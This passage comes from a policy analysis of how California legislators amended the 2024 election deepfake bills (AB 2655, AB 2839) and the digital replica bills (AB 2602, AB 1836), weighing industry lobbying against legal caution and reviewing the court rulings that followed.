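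| Let platforms take down a candidate's labeled deepfake of themselves | Platforms have their own free speech rights, and Section 230 protects their moderation | None |

The July amendments changed the bill's knowledge standard. The earlier text applied a malice test to the person who made the deepfake, even though the platform faced the lawsuit. The court would presume malice if the content would fundamentally mislead a reasonable person, so a platform might have had to show what a stranger had been thinking. The amendments replaced this test with a similar one for the platform itself.

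Berman had already taken a step toward excluding private messages on April 1, when he removed "messaging platform" from the bill's definition of a platform. But a reader comparing only the definitions would miss that the bill still covered "sending", so it might have reached private messages on social networks.

The attorneys' fees are a more doubtful case. AB 2655 had never allowed damages, so without fees a plaintiff could get only a court order. Supporters hoped this limit would avoid a conflict with Section 230. Staff noted that some courts, including California's Supreme Court, had applied Section 230 to court orders too, though staff considered the question unsettled nationally. They wrote that the bill would probably face a legal challenge and was "arguably" vulnerable to one.

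### Lobbying or legal caution?

Four of the five amendments in the table don't match anything in the trade groups' June letter. That is evidence that legislators weren't working from the industry's published requests, but it doesn't rule out lobbying. The groups sent another letter after the June 11 amendments, and staff quoted only parts of it. The groups could also have raised these points in meetings.

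Civil liberties groups also opposed the bill and had their own reasons to want several of the same edits. ACLU California Action argued that political speech is protected even when it is false or confusing, whatever technology people use to make it. Oakland Privacy, a local group that campaigns against surveillance, warned that platforms would remove genuine content. It thanked legislators for raising the standard of knowledge but still opposed the bill. The amendments on retention and private messages suited its general aims, although neither subject comes up in the passages that the California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes from its letter.

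With so many groups on the same side, the matching edits are weak evidence of any one group's influence. Comparison with AB 2839 is more informative, because the same committee considered both bills on the same day. AB 2839 also made losing defendants pay the plaintiff's attorneys' fees, but staff reported no agreement to remove that provision. The difference is explained by Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for other people's posts but doesn't protect campaigns that distribute their own ads. Legislators who simply wanted to discourage lawsuits could have removed the fees from both bills.

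The comparison is imperfect because the technology trade groups opposed AB 2655 but are not among AB 2839's listed opponents. They could have asked privately to have the fees removed. But the staff's explanation fits both bills, and the groups' June letter doesn't mention fees. The evidence that legal caution was the reason is therefore stronger for this change than for any other.

The committee's explanations warrant some caution. Judiciary staff review bills for legal problems, so they would tend to give a legal reason for an amendment even if the bill's author had agreed to it mainly to please an opponent. Berman and the bill's sponsor, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, also had an interest in describing concessions as legal fixes, because a change that makes a law more likely to survive looks better to supporters than one that industry demanded.

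Lobbying and legal caution can also be part of the same process. Staff supported the amendment on candidates' own deepfakes by citing court challenges to Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms moderate content. NetChoice, one of the groups lobbying against AB 2655, had brought those challenges. An industry group can change what legislators consider legally safe by suing over similar laws elsewhere. If legislators give up a clause because they expect NetChoice to sue, NetChoice has influenced the bill, even if the legislators describe their decision as purely legal.

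Private legal advice would help distinguish between the two explanations, but California keeps it confidential. If a memo from the Legislative Counsel had warned about attorneys' fees before any opponent did, legal caution would be the better explanation. If a lobbyist had supplied the argument and the lawyers only confirmed it, both explanations would be right.

Legislators revised the bill's findings with a court challenge in mind. The April text, as published by the California Legislature, ended its findings with the need to prevent deepfakes for a limited time around elections. By August 23, legislators had added that the law's provisions were "narrowly tailored to support California's compelling interest" in free and fair elections, wording taken from the constitutional test. The addition did nothing for platforms or civil liberties groups, so legal caution explains it much better than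 lobbying does. It was also easy to make because it changed no one's duties.

### The August rewrite

The largest change came on August 23, a week before the session ended. Until then, the bill required platforms to find and block deceptive content even if no one had complained. The final text, published by the California Legislature, requires them to remove or label only what Californians report, and gives them 72 hours to do it. Platforms must also remove identical or very similar copies of anything they have already taken down.

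The official summary attached to the law does not reflect this change. It still describes a duty to "block the posting" of deceptive content, and CalMatters (2024) and Plural both reproduce that summary. A researcher who compared only the summaries would conclude that the main duty had barely changed since July.

Legal caution doesn't explain the rewrite well. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), which Judiciary staff cited in July, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protects a platform even after someone has told it about a harmful post. Requiring platforms to act only after a report therefore did little to help the state with Section 230, though it might have strengthened the argument that the law was narrowly tailored.

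The industry had a clear interest in the change. It had complained in letters that tools for detecting deepfakes were "an evolving and imperfect science", and the new text relieved platforms of the duty to check everything their users post. Oakland Privacy had criticized reliance on reports, which it said might be "inaccurate, politically motivated, or malicious". Unlike most of the July edits, this one favored the platforms over at least one civil liberties group. It is only moderate evidence of industry influence, because the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Elections (2024) had doubted in April that platforms could identify such content accurately on a large scale, and legislators might have come to agree with them.

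Another August edit closely follows an objection from Oakland Privacy. The group asked how a platform could know what "every candidate in every city, county, state and federal election" had said. The August 23 text published by the California Legislature narrowed the definition of a candidate to people running for president, state superintendent of schools, or voter-nominated offices, such as governor, state legislator and member of Congress. Candidates for mayor, city council and most other local offices lost the law's protection. The same amendments removed poll workers and other temporary staff from the definition of elections officials.

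The edit closely matches Oakland Privacy's objection, but the Assembly committee's staff had made the same point four months before the edit, noting that a platform would have to know the candidates and dates of even small local elections. The staff may deserve some of the credit. The edit also made compliance cheaper for the trade groups' members.

The trade groups did not get their main request, which was for legislators to hold the people who make deepfakes responsible instead of the platforms. They recommended a Washington state law that does this. They also objected to the million-user threshold and to short deadlines, citing a California law that gives platforms up to 30 days to make a final decision on reports of child sexual abuse material. The final text kept the platforms' liability, the threshold and the 36-hour deadline for replying to a report, and gave platforms 72 hours to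 act.

Legislators revealed the most about their priorities when they refused to shift liability away from platforms. Removing platforms' duties would have satisfied the industry and been the surest way to avoid a challenge under Section 230. If legislators had only wanted to appease the industry or protect the bill in court, they would have made this change. They were willing to narrow the bill for both reasons, but not to give up its purpose.

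### Malice and satire in AB 2839

AB 2839 covered ads and other election communications that falsely showed a candidate, official or voting machine in certain harmful ways. It applied from 120 days before an election through election day, and for another 60 days to content about elections officials and equipment. Anyone who received the material could sue.

According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Elections* (2024), which analyzes the June 24 version, "recent amendments" had added a requirement of malice. The bill now covered only people who distributed the content knowing it was false or with reckless disregard for the truth. Staff wrote that this "mirrors the test" in *Sullivan*. The wording therefore clearly comes from that case, and legal caution is a good explanation for it.

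The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had complained that the bill burdened people who distributed deceptive content whether or not they knew it was manipulated. The new requirement resolved much of this complaint, so the quoted passage may have been written about an earlier version. But the group also wanted the bill to cover only people who publish the content directly. The June version still covered people who passed on someone else's material, and the foundation remained opposed.

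Staff were more confident about AB 2839 than about AB 2655. They thought it might face a challenge but was "arguably narrowly tailored". They also reported an agreement to reword its exception for candidates who publish labeled deepfakes of themselves, because the old wording might seem to authorize candidates to deceive voters. A similar edit to AB 2655 instead protected the platforms' right to remove such content. A researcher who saw only the two edits would probably give them the same explanation.

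The treatment of satire changed in the opposite direction. The July report lists satire and parody among the exemptions and mentions no conditions. The law as signed exempts them only if they carry a label saying the content has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody. The label requirement restricts more speech, so it is hard to explain as legal caution.

Politics is a better explanation. In late July, Elon Musk shared a parody ad with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris, and Newsom responded that he would soon sign a bill to make such manipulation illegal. If AB 2839 had fully exempted satire, it might not have covered that video. The timing fits, but no public document connects the video to the label, so this is weak evidence that Newsom influenced the clause. Legislators also made AB 2839, which the July report had not listed as an urgent bill, take effect immediately, in time for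 the November election.

### Who got the broadcaster exemption

The June version of AB 2839 exempted radio and television stations when they were paid to run deceptive content, or when they aired it in a news program and acknowledged it was deceptive. The California Broadcasters Association supported the bill. DirecTV, Dish Network, the Motion Picture Association and the Streaming Innovation Alliance opposed it. Staff didn't quote letters from these five groups, so their exact requests aren't public, but the split suggests the exemption suited traditional stations better than satellite and streaming companies.

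AB 2839 as signed defines a "broadcasting station" to include cable, streaming and satellite operators, along with the companies that produce their programs. AB 2655 had no exemption for broadcasters until August 23, when legislators added one with the same definition. The exemption addressed the satellite and streaming companies' most obvious objection. It may also have satisfied the Motion Picture Association, whose members include companies with large streaming services. The association also lobbied that year on laws about performers' likenesses, and it may have had other concerns about films that portray real people.

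Precedent explains part of the new definition. Berman's 2019 law exempted cable and satellite operators as well as stations, and AB 2655 lost that exemption when he rewrote the bill in March. Restoring it would have been natural even without pressure. But the 2019 law didn't mention streaming services. They were added weeks after a streaming group registered its opposition, which is moderate evidence that the industry influenced the definition.

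Federal law explains another part. The Communications Act bars stations from censoring ads by legally qualified candidates. In 1959 the Supreme Court ruled that a station can't be liable for defamation in such an ad because it has no power to remove the false statement. A state law that punished stations for running candidates' deepfakes would create the same conflict. The rule doesn't cover ads from independent groups such as super PACs, which stations can reject.

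Other states' laws help to show how much of California's exemption was legally necessary:

| State | Treatment of broadcasters |
|---|---|
| Texas (2019) | No exemption in its ban on deepfake videos meant to affect an election |
| Minnesota | Exempts broadcasters and cable systems when federal law requires them to carry a candidate's deepfake |
| Washington (2023) | Holds the ad's sponsor liable, and a company that carries the ad only in limited cases, such as when it removes the disclosure |
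| California, 2019 law | Exempts stations, cable and satellite whenever they are paid to run the content |
| California, AB 2655 | Exempts paid content if federal law requires the station to run it, or if the station has told the advertiser its rules on deceptive content |

Minnesota's exemption is close to the minimum that federal law requires. AB 2655 goes further by also letting a station avoid liability for a super PAC's ad if it gives the buyer suitable rules in advance. Its exemption is still narrower than the one in the 2019 law, which set no such condition. Federal requirements can explain the protection for candidates' ads, but protecting stations that run other ads was a policy choice that benefited broadcasters.

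There is less evidence that state associations asked for these exemptions than the pattern suggests. In California, the broadcasters' association supported a bill that exempted its members, and it would have had an obvious reason to oppose one that didn't. It probably asked for the exemption, but its support doesn't show whether it proposed the clause or accepted wording from the 2019 law. The Washington law is even weaker evidence, because the technology trade groups praised it for protecting every company that carries ads, not just broadcasters.

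The exemption may also have made AB 2839 harder to defend. Courts are suspicious of laws that restrict some speakers and exempt others spreading the same message. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had objected to exceptions "for only some types of republishers". If legislators had cared only about the law surviving in court, they would have had good reason to protect everyone who passed on a deepfake without malice, not just favored industries.

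### What the rulings show

Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris parody, sued on the day Newsom signed the laws. On October 2, 2024, Judge John Mendez of the federal district court in Sacramento blocked nearly all of AB 2839 while the case continued. He wrote that most of it acted as "a hammer instead of a scalpel". He noted that the law covered content merely "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate, a broader category than defamation. He also found that the required label, which had to be as large as any other text in the video, could fill the screen of a parody like Kohls's.

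Musk's social network X, the video site Rumble and the satirical website The Babylon Bee also brought challenges. In August 2025, Mendez ruled that Section 230 overrides AB 2655, without deciding whether the law also violated the First Amendment. Later that month he ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. These decisions by one trial judge don't bind other courts.

The ruling on AB 2655 suggests that the edits made to avoid Section 230 were not enough. Legislators had removed attorneys' fees, so that plaintiffs could get only court orders, and raised the standard of knowledge. The judge still found the law invalid, so these amendments did not change the outcome.

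The staff may still have been sincerely worried about the courts. In July 2024 they described the law on court orders as unsettled and warned that the bill might fail in court even after the amendments. Their sincerity is more likely because they gave this warning before anyone had sued, and because it was awkward for a bill that their committee went on to pass. They were less accurate about AB 2839, which they considered the safer bill and which Mendez blocked 15 days after Newsom signed it.

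The rulings are better evidence about the changes legislators didn't make. Mendez rejected AB 2655 because it made platforms responsible for their users' posts, which was close to the trade groups' main objection and was also the staff's first legal concern. Legislators had chosen to require a satire label in AB 2839, and that gave him another reason to block that law. A legislature guided mainly by legal caution would probably have dropped the platform provision and never added the label requirement.

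## Digital replica laws: bargaining between performers and film studios

On July 2, 2024, the California Senate committee that considered the two election deepfake bills also heard two bills on digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated copies of a person's voice or likeness. AB 2602, by Assemblymember Ash Kalra, deals with contracts that let a company replicate a living performer, and AB 1836, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, deals with replicas of the dead. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA sponsored both.

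The Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the large film studios, initially opposed both bills but was no longer listed as an opponent of either before the final votes. Most groups that won changes to California's other AI bills kept opposing them. There is better evidence of a bargain when a group wins changes and then stops opposing the bill than when it continues to oppose it.

### What performers and studios wanted

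Studios had used digital replicas for years, for instance to finish *Furious 7* after the actor Paul Walker died. Performers feared that a company could scan them once and then stop hiring them. Kalra's office gave legislators an example of a contract that let a company use an actor's "simulated" voice and likeness "throughout the universe and in perpetuity".

SAG-AFTRA's 2023 strike ended in a contract that requires "clear and conspicuous" consent and a "reasonably specific description of the intended use", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2602* (2024). TheWrap reported in *California Senate Passes AI Protection Bill Endorsed by SAG-AFTRA* that AB 2602 would extend similar terms to commercials, video games and nonunion work. The contract's protections did not cover dead performers, whose families SAG-AFTRA also wanted to protect. Jodi Long, a union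 vice president, told senators that people should be able to die without becoming "someone else's unpaid digital puppet", according to SAG-AFTRA.

The studios wanted to keep editing footage freely and to make films about real people without asking their heirs. They had won a similar dispute over a 1999 California bill, sponsored by Fred Astaire's widow and the actors' union, that at one stage required heirs' consent for digitally altered performances. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1836* (2024), legislators removed the clause after the studios' association called it too broad. California's law on dead celebrities kept a wide exemption for films, books and other expressive works, which the bill AB 1836 was meant to narrow.

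### AB 2602: from opponent to neutral

Kalra introduced AB 2602 on February 14, 2024, as a new version of an earlier bill, according to the Office of Assemblymember Ash Kalra (2024). By mid-April, the bill canceled a replica clause that did not "clearly define and detail all of the proposed uses" if the performer also had no lawyer or union. The MPA's position was "oppose unless amended", and it argued that the bill would override the contract the studios and the union had just signed.

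The privacy committee's staff wrote that the next amendments reflected most of the clarifications the MPA had requested. The April 25 text required only a "reasonably specific description of the intended uses", a phrase from the union contract. It no longer required a standalone agreement, so the terms could go in an employment contract if the performer signed or initialed them separately. It also adopted AB 1836's definition of a digital replica, as the MPA had asked.

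Kalra amended the bill again on June 10. Under the new text, a clause that didn't specifically describe the intended uses was still valid if those uses fit the rest of the contract and the "fundamental character" of what the performer had recorded. This protected ordinary editing. The Joint Policy Committee's *California Artificial Intelligence AI Performer Bills Summary* (2024), written for advertisers, says that the MPA had complained that the bill would interfere with common post-production techniques, and that it became neutral after legislators amended the language to address this. Complete Music Update (2024) gives much the same account, perhaps from the same source.

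The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2602* (2024), prepared for the July 2 hearing, lists no opponents and includes the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), which represents record companies, among the supporters. The MPA therefore seems to have stopped opposing the bill between April 23 and the start of July. The bill was amended twice in that period, and the June amendments are the likelier cause because they dealt with editing. In OPB's *A bill to protect performers from unauthorized AI heads to California governor* (2024), published on August 30, an MPA representative confirmed that the group was neutral.

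When Newsom signed the bill on September 17, Assemblymember Ash Kalra credited "feedback" from the MPA and the RIAA, according to his office. Kalra had an interest in making the law look balanced, but the committee's staff had already reported the MPA's requests in April. Kalra's statement, the staff's report and the change of position are together strong evidence that the studios influenced the text.

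The law cancels a clause only if three conditions are all met: the replica replaces work the performer would have done in person, the clause's description is too vague, and the performer had no suitable representation. A specific clause can therefore still bind a performer who had no lawyer. OPB overstated this protection when it described the law as requiring informed consent and representation by a union or lawyer. The privacy committee's own analysis also misstates the rule in one passage, although it prints the correct text a few pages later.

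### AB 1836: the exemptions for film, news and parody

Under Bauer-Kahan's January text, anyone who distributed a replica of a dead celebrity in a film or sound recording would have been liable for at least $10,000 if the replica related to the celebrity's work. The text listed no exempt uses for replicas. Read literally, it did not even protect a studio that had the heirs' permission.

In April, the privacy committee, which Bauer-Kahan chaired, limited the bill to replicas made without consent and added five exemptions:

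- news, public affairs and sports broadcasts
- comment, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody
- portrayals of people as themselves in an audiovisual work, unless the work is meant to pass as an authentic recording and does so
- fleeting or incidental uses
- advertisements for works in the first three groups

The committee's analysis links these changes to opponents' requests. CCIA had asked for a list of protected uses. The MPA had asked for a definition that covered only "highly realistic" replicas, and Bauer-Kahan narrowed it along those lines.

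However, the exemptions applied only "to the extent the use is protected by the First Amendment". The MPA objected that a filmmaker would have to win a constitutional argument before relying on an exemption. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1836* (2024) quotes the MPA's request to delete this condition and reports that Bauer-Kahan agreed. The July 3 text omits the condition.

This is strong evidence that the MPA caused the deletion, partly because other opponents had asked for a different change. The *Joint Letter for CA AB 1836 Oppose* (2024), from CCIA, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, kept the condition in its proposed text and added an exemption for any other use that the First Amendment protects.

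The July agreement also reworded the exemption for portraying real people. It now covered documentaries and portrayals "in a historical or biographical manner, including some degree of fictionalization". Mentioning fictionalization gave makers of biographical films more certainty, but the new wording may exempt fewer films overall. A comedy set in the present, with a dead star appearing as herself, could have qualified under the April wording but might not under the July wording. A coder should record the edit as both a gain and a possible loss for studios.

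### Opponents who stayed opposed

The technology groups also got some wording that resembled their requests, but legislators refused their main request, a knowledge standard that would have made a company liable only if it knew that the heirs had not consented. The three groups did not change their position, and in CCIA's *Veto Request Letter CA AB 1836* (2024), sent on September 3, they asked Newsom to veto the bill.

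Searching for text that matches the groups' proposals would give a different impression of their success. In their June letter, they "suggested" five exemptions, but four were already in the bill. They also proposed adding "highly realistic" to the definition of a digital replica, and the final definition contains those words. Yet they still objected to the definition in September because it had dropped an earlier test, which they wanted restored, of whether an ordinary person could tell the replica from the real voice or likeness.

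The groups remained opposed, so these matches did not satisfy them. The MPA had also asked for "highly realistic" two months earlier, so the shared phrase is weak evidence that the technology groups influenced the definition.

### Wording from Tennessee and Congress

California's list of exemptions had already appeared in much the same form in Tennessee's ELVIS Act, signed in March 2024, which protects people's voices and likenesses from unauthorized copying, including by AI. The Tennessee act exempts the same five kinds of use, in the same order and in nearly the same words, and includes the First Amendment condition. California's April text also called an exempt use "a fair use and not a violation of an individual right", which closely follows Tennessee's wording. Drafters had removed that phrase by the May 2 version.

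CCIA's request may explain why California added a list, but the list's wording comes from Tennessee's law. Tennessee kept the First Amendment condition that the MPA persuaded Bauer-Kahan to delete from California's bill, so filmmakers got a stronger exemption in California.

Tennessee's committees do not publish staff reports like California's, so it is harder to find out who asked for the exemptions in its law. The music industry was the law's main backer, and *California Considers a Digital Replica Law for the Dead* (Rothman, 2024) also linked the wave of state bills to the recording industry's concerns. But an exemption for portraying real people on screen does little for record companies. Film studios are a more likely source, though benefiting from the exemption is only weak evidence that they asked for it.

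California's August amendments also borrowed from elsewhere. The version of AB 1836 printed on August 15 let record companies sue over replicas of musicians they had under contract. Its wording was close to that of Tennessee's law. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Senate Third Reading Packet* (2024), the musician "and" the company may sue. AB 1836 covers only dead performers, who cannot sue, so the drafters evidently took the sentence from a text that also covers the living.

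The two California bills share a final definition of a digital replica that closely follows the one in the NO FAKES Act, introduced in the US Senate on July 31, 2024. Both definitions exclude remixing, sampling and remastering that the copyright holder has authorized. The federal bill also has an exemption for documentaries and biographical works that closely resembles the one Bauer-Kahan had accepted four weeks earlier. California's wording of the exemption became public first, so it can't have been copied from the published federal bill. The negotiators may have been working from a shared draft.

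California's SB 683, enacted in 2025, made it easier to get a quick court order under the state's older law against unauthorized uses of a living person's likeness. The bill did not repeat the list, but the older law already exempted news, public affairs, sports and political campaigns. That law has no separate exemption for documentaries or parody, partly because it deals with products and advertising. Because the existing exemptions predate SB 683, they are not evidence of lobbying in 2025.

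### What a move to neutral shows

A group's move from "oppose" to "neutral" soon after an amendment is better evidence of a bargain than a match between the group's wording and the bill's. Matching wording may come from a shared source. In AB 2602, the phrase "reasonably specific description" came from a contract that the studios and the union had both accepted, so the wording alone could not show which side wanted it in the bill.

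When a group drops its opposition after an amendment, it gives legislators something in return. The MPA stopped opposing AB 2602 just after legislators amended it, and it would have had less reason to do so if it had not cared about the amendments. The timing also helps to distinguish the MPA from other groups that had wanted a weaker bill. But even a clear move to neutral shows only that the group could accept the new text. Legislators might have made the same amendments for another reason.

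The official lists of positions also need checking. The table compares what different documents say about the MPA.

| Date in 2024 | AB 2602 | AB 1836 |
|---|---|---|
| April hearings | Oppose unless amended | Oppose unless amended in the summary, but missing from the list |
| July 2 hearing | Not listed as an opponent | Opposed |
| August 20 floor analysis | Not covered | Missing from the list of opponents, but the text still calls it one |
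| August 30 news report | Neutral | Not covered |

The lists from April and August do not name the MPA as an opponent of AB 1836, so a researcher who used only those lists would miss its opposition. The background paragraph in August still describes the MPA as opposed. The August list is probably more reliable, because staff had verified it on August 20, while the paragraph repeats wording from July. The same analysis also quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation's complaint about a clause that legislators had removed in April. Still, the MPA's absence from the list is weaker evidence that it dropped its opposition than a statement of neutrality would be, and the MPA does not seem to have made one about AB 1836.

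A group may also become neutral because it expects to lose. The Assembly passed AB 2602 by 62 to 0 in May (Plural Policy, *AB 2602*, 2024) and AB 1836 by 59 to 0 (Plural Policy, *AB 1836*, 2024). The studios were unlikely to defeat either bill, and they would have to negotiate with SAG-AFTRA again. A group in that position might accept a minor amendment as a dignified way to drop its opposition. This explanation is less complete for AB 2602, because the June exception for editing gave the studios something they had specifically wanted.

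The MPA could also have traded concessions between the two bills, with SAG-AFTRA accepting wider film exemptions in AB 1836 in return for the studios' neutrality on AB 2602. The union sponsored both bills, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Agenda* (2024) lists them for the same day. The MPA had apparently dropped its opposition to AB 2602 by the time it won the July changes to AB 1836. No public document shows such a trade, but a researcher who studied only one of the bills would have no reason to consider it.

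The MPA and SAG-AFTRA both endorsed the federal NO FAKES Act at the end of July 2024, after the hearing where the MPA still opposed AB 1836 and before the August list that omits the MPA. The studios may have stopped opposing AB 1836 because of that wider agreement, because Bauer-Kahan had met their request, or for both reasons. Any letter the MPA sent to legislative committees after July 3 could help settle the question.
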